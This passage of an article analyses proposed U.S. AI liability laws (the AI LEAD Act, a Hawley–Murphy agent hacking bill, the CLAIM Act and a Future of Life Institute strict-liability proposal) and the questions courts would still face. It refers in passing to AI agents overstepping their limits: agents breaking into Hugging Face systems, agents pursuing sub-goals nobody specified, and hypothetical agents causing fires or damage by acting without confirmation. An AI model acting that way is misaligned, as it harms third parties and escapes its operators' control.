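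None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, combines fault with strict liability. An injured person could sue over a failure to take reasonable care in design or inadequate warnings. For a design claim, they would ordinarily have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They could also sue over a broken promise about the product or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

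The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer could not argue that a sub-goal it had not specified fell outside the design. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, so Heyneman, PocketOS and Scott Shambaugh might all have claims if they could prove the other elements. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even if the harm occurred before then.

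But the bill fits the Hugging Face breach badly. Its design and defect rules apply to a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution, and most of the agents in that breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. Ramakrishnan likewise lists internal use among the things that product liability does not cover well. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which writes from the defence side, objected that the bill would base a federal framework on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

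Hawley's second proposal, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, directly targets such breaches. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the federal hacking statute to make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators of an agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage.

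For a developer, that is essentially a negligence standard. It would spare LASST the difficulty of proving that OpenAI knew about the intrusion, because OpenAI certainly knew that agents assigned to hack could do so. The argument would then be about the safeguards. Roll Call, however, describes the developer's standard as reckless design, which would be much harder to prove. The difference matters especially for criminal charges, since criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it.

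Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further with her CLAIM Act, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as draft legislation. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the three congressional proposals, it comes closest to Weil's position on compensation.

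The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a narrower rule in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Developers would be strictly liable only if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The rule would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Deployers and users would be exempt from it, but existing negligence claims would remain.

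The high threshold addresses much of the worry about deterring useful products, since a developer would owe nothing extra for deleted files or bad bookings. But it limits strict liability to the accidents companies are least able to pay for. A large developer could pay for a $1 billion accident but not for a pandemic, and the institute's summary includes neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages like Weil's.

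### What courts would still have to decide

Strict liability would spare a court from judging the developer's conduct, but some of the same questions would come back under other names.

Under the AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground, the resident burned in the stove fire would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would have to prove that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill does not define a defect for that purpose. The resident would point to the missing confirmation step as the defect, and the developer would reply that people buy agents so that they do not have to confirm everything. A court would then weigh the danger of omitting the step against the inconvenience of requiring it, much as it would when deciding breach in a negligence case.

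A rule with no defect requirement, like the institute's, avoids that argument but makes liability depend more on causation. Suppose a hospital's agent recommends an operation that is the best choice for a patient but carries a 1% risk of death, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived a little longer without the recommendation, so in one sense it caused the death. If the developer had to pay, it would be insuring the hospital against bad luck. To avoid that result, the court has to compare the recommendation with what a good one would have been. It doesn't need a comparison like this when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

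Misuse raises a similar problem. If a terrorist uses a model, several textbooks and a stolen sample to make a weapon, the court has to decide whether the model helped enough to make its developer liable. For models whose weights anyone can download, the Future of Life Institute would limit liability to catastrophes that are "reasonably foreseeable" within five years of release. Courts would then face the same dispute over how broadly to describe a harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable.

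Courts would also still have to decide whether other parties took reasonable care. If the maker of the heating agent were strictly liable for the flooded shop, it would want the building manager to pay a share for supplying an out-of-date plan, and the court would have to decide whether a reasonable manager would have checked the plan first. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a product can be liable alongside its developer, each for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. Otherwise, the bill would not cover most deployers unless they deliberately misused the product or the developer could not pay. A shopkeeper who blamed the manager for giving the agent control of the cable would therefore have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.
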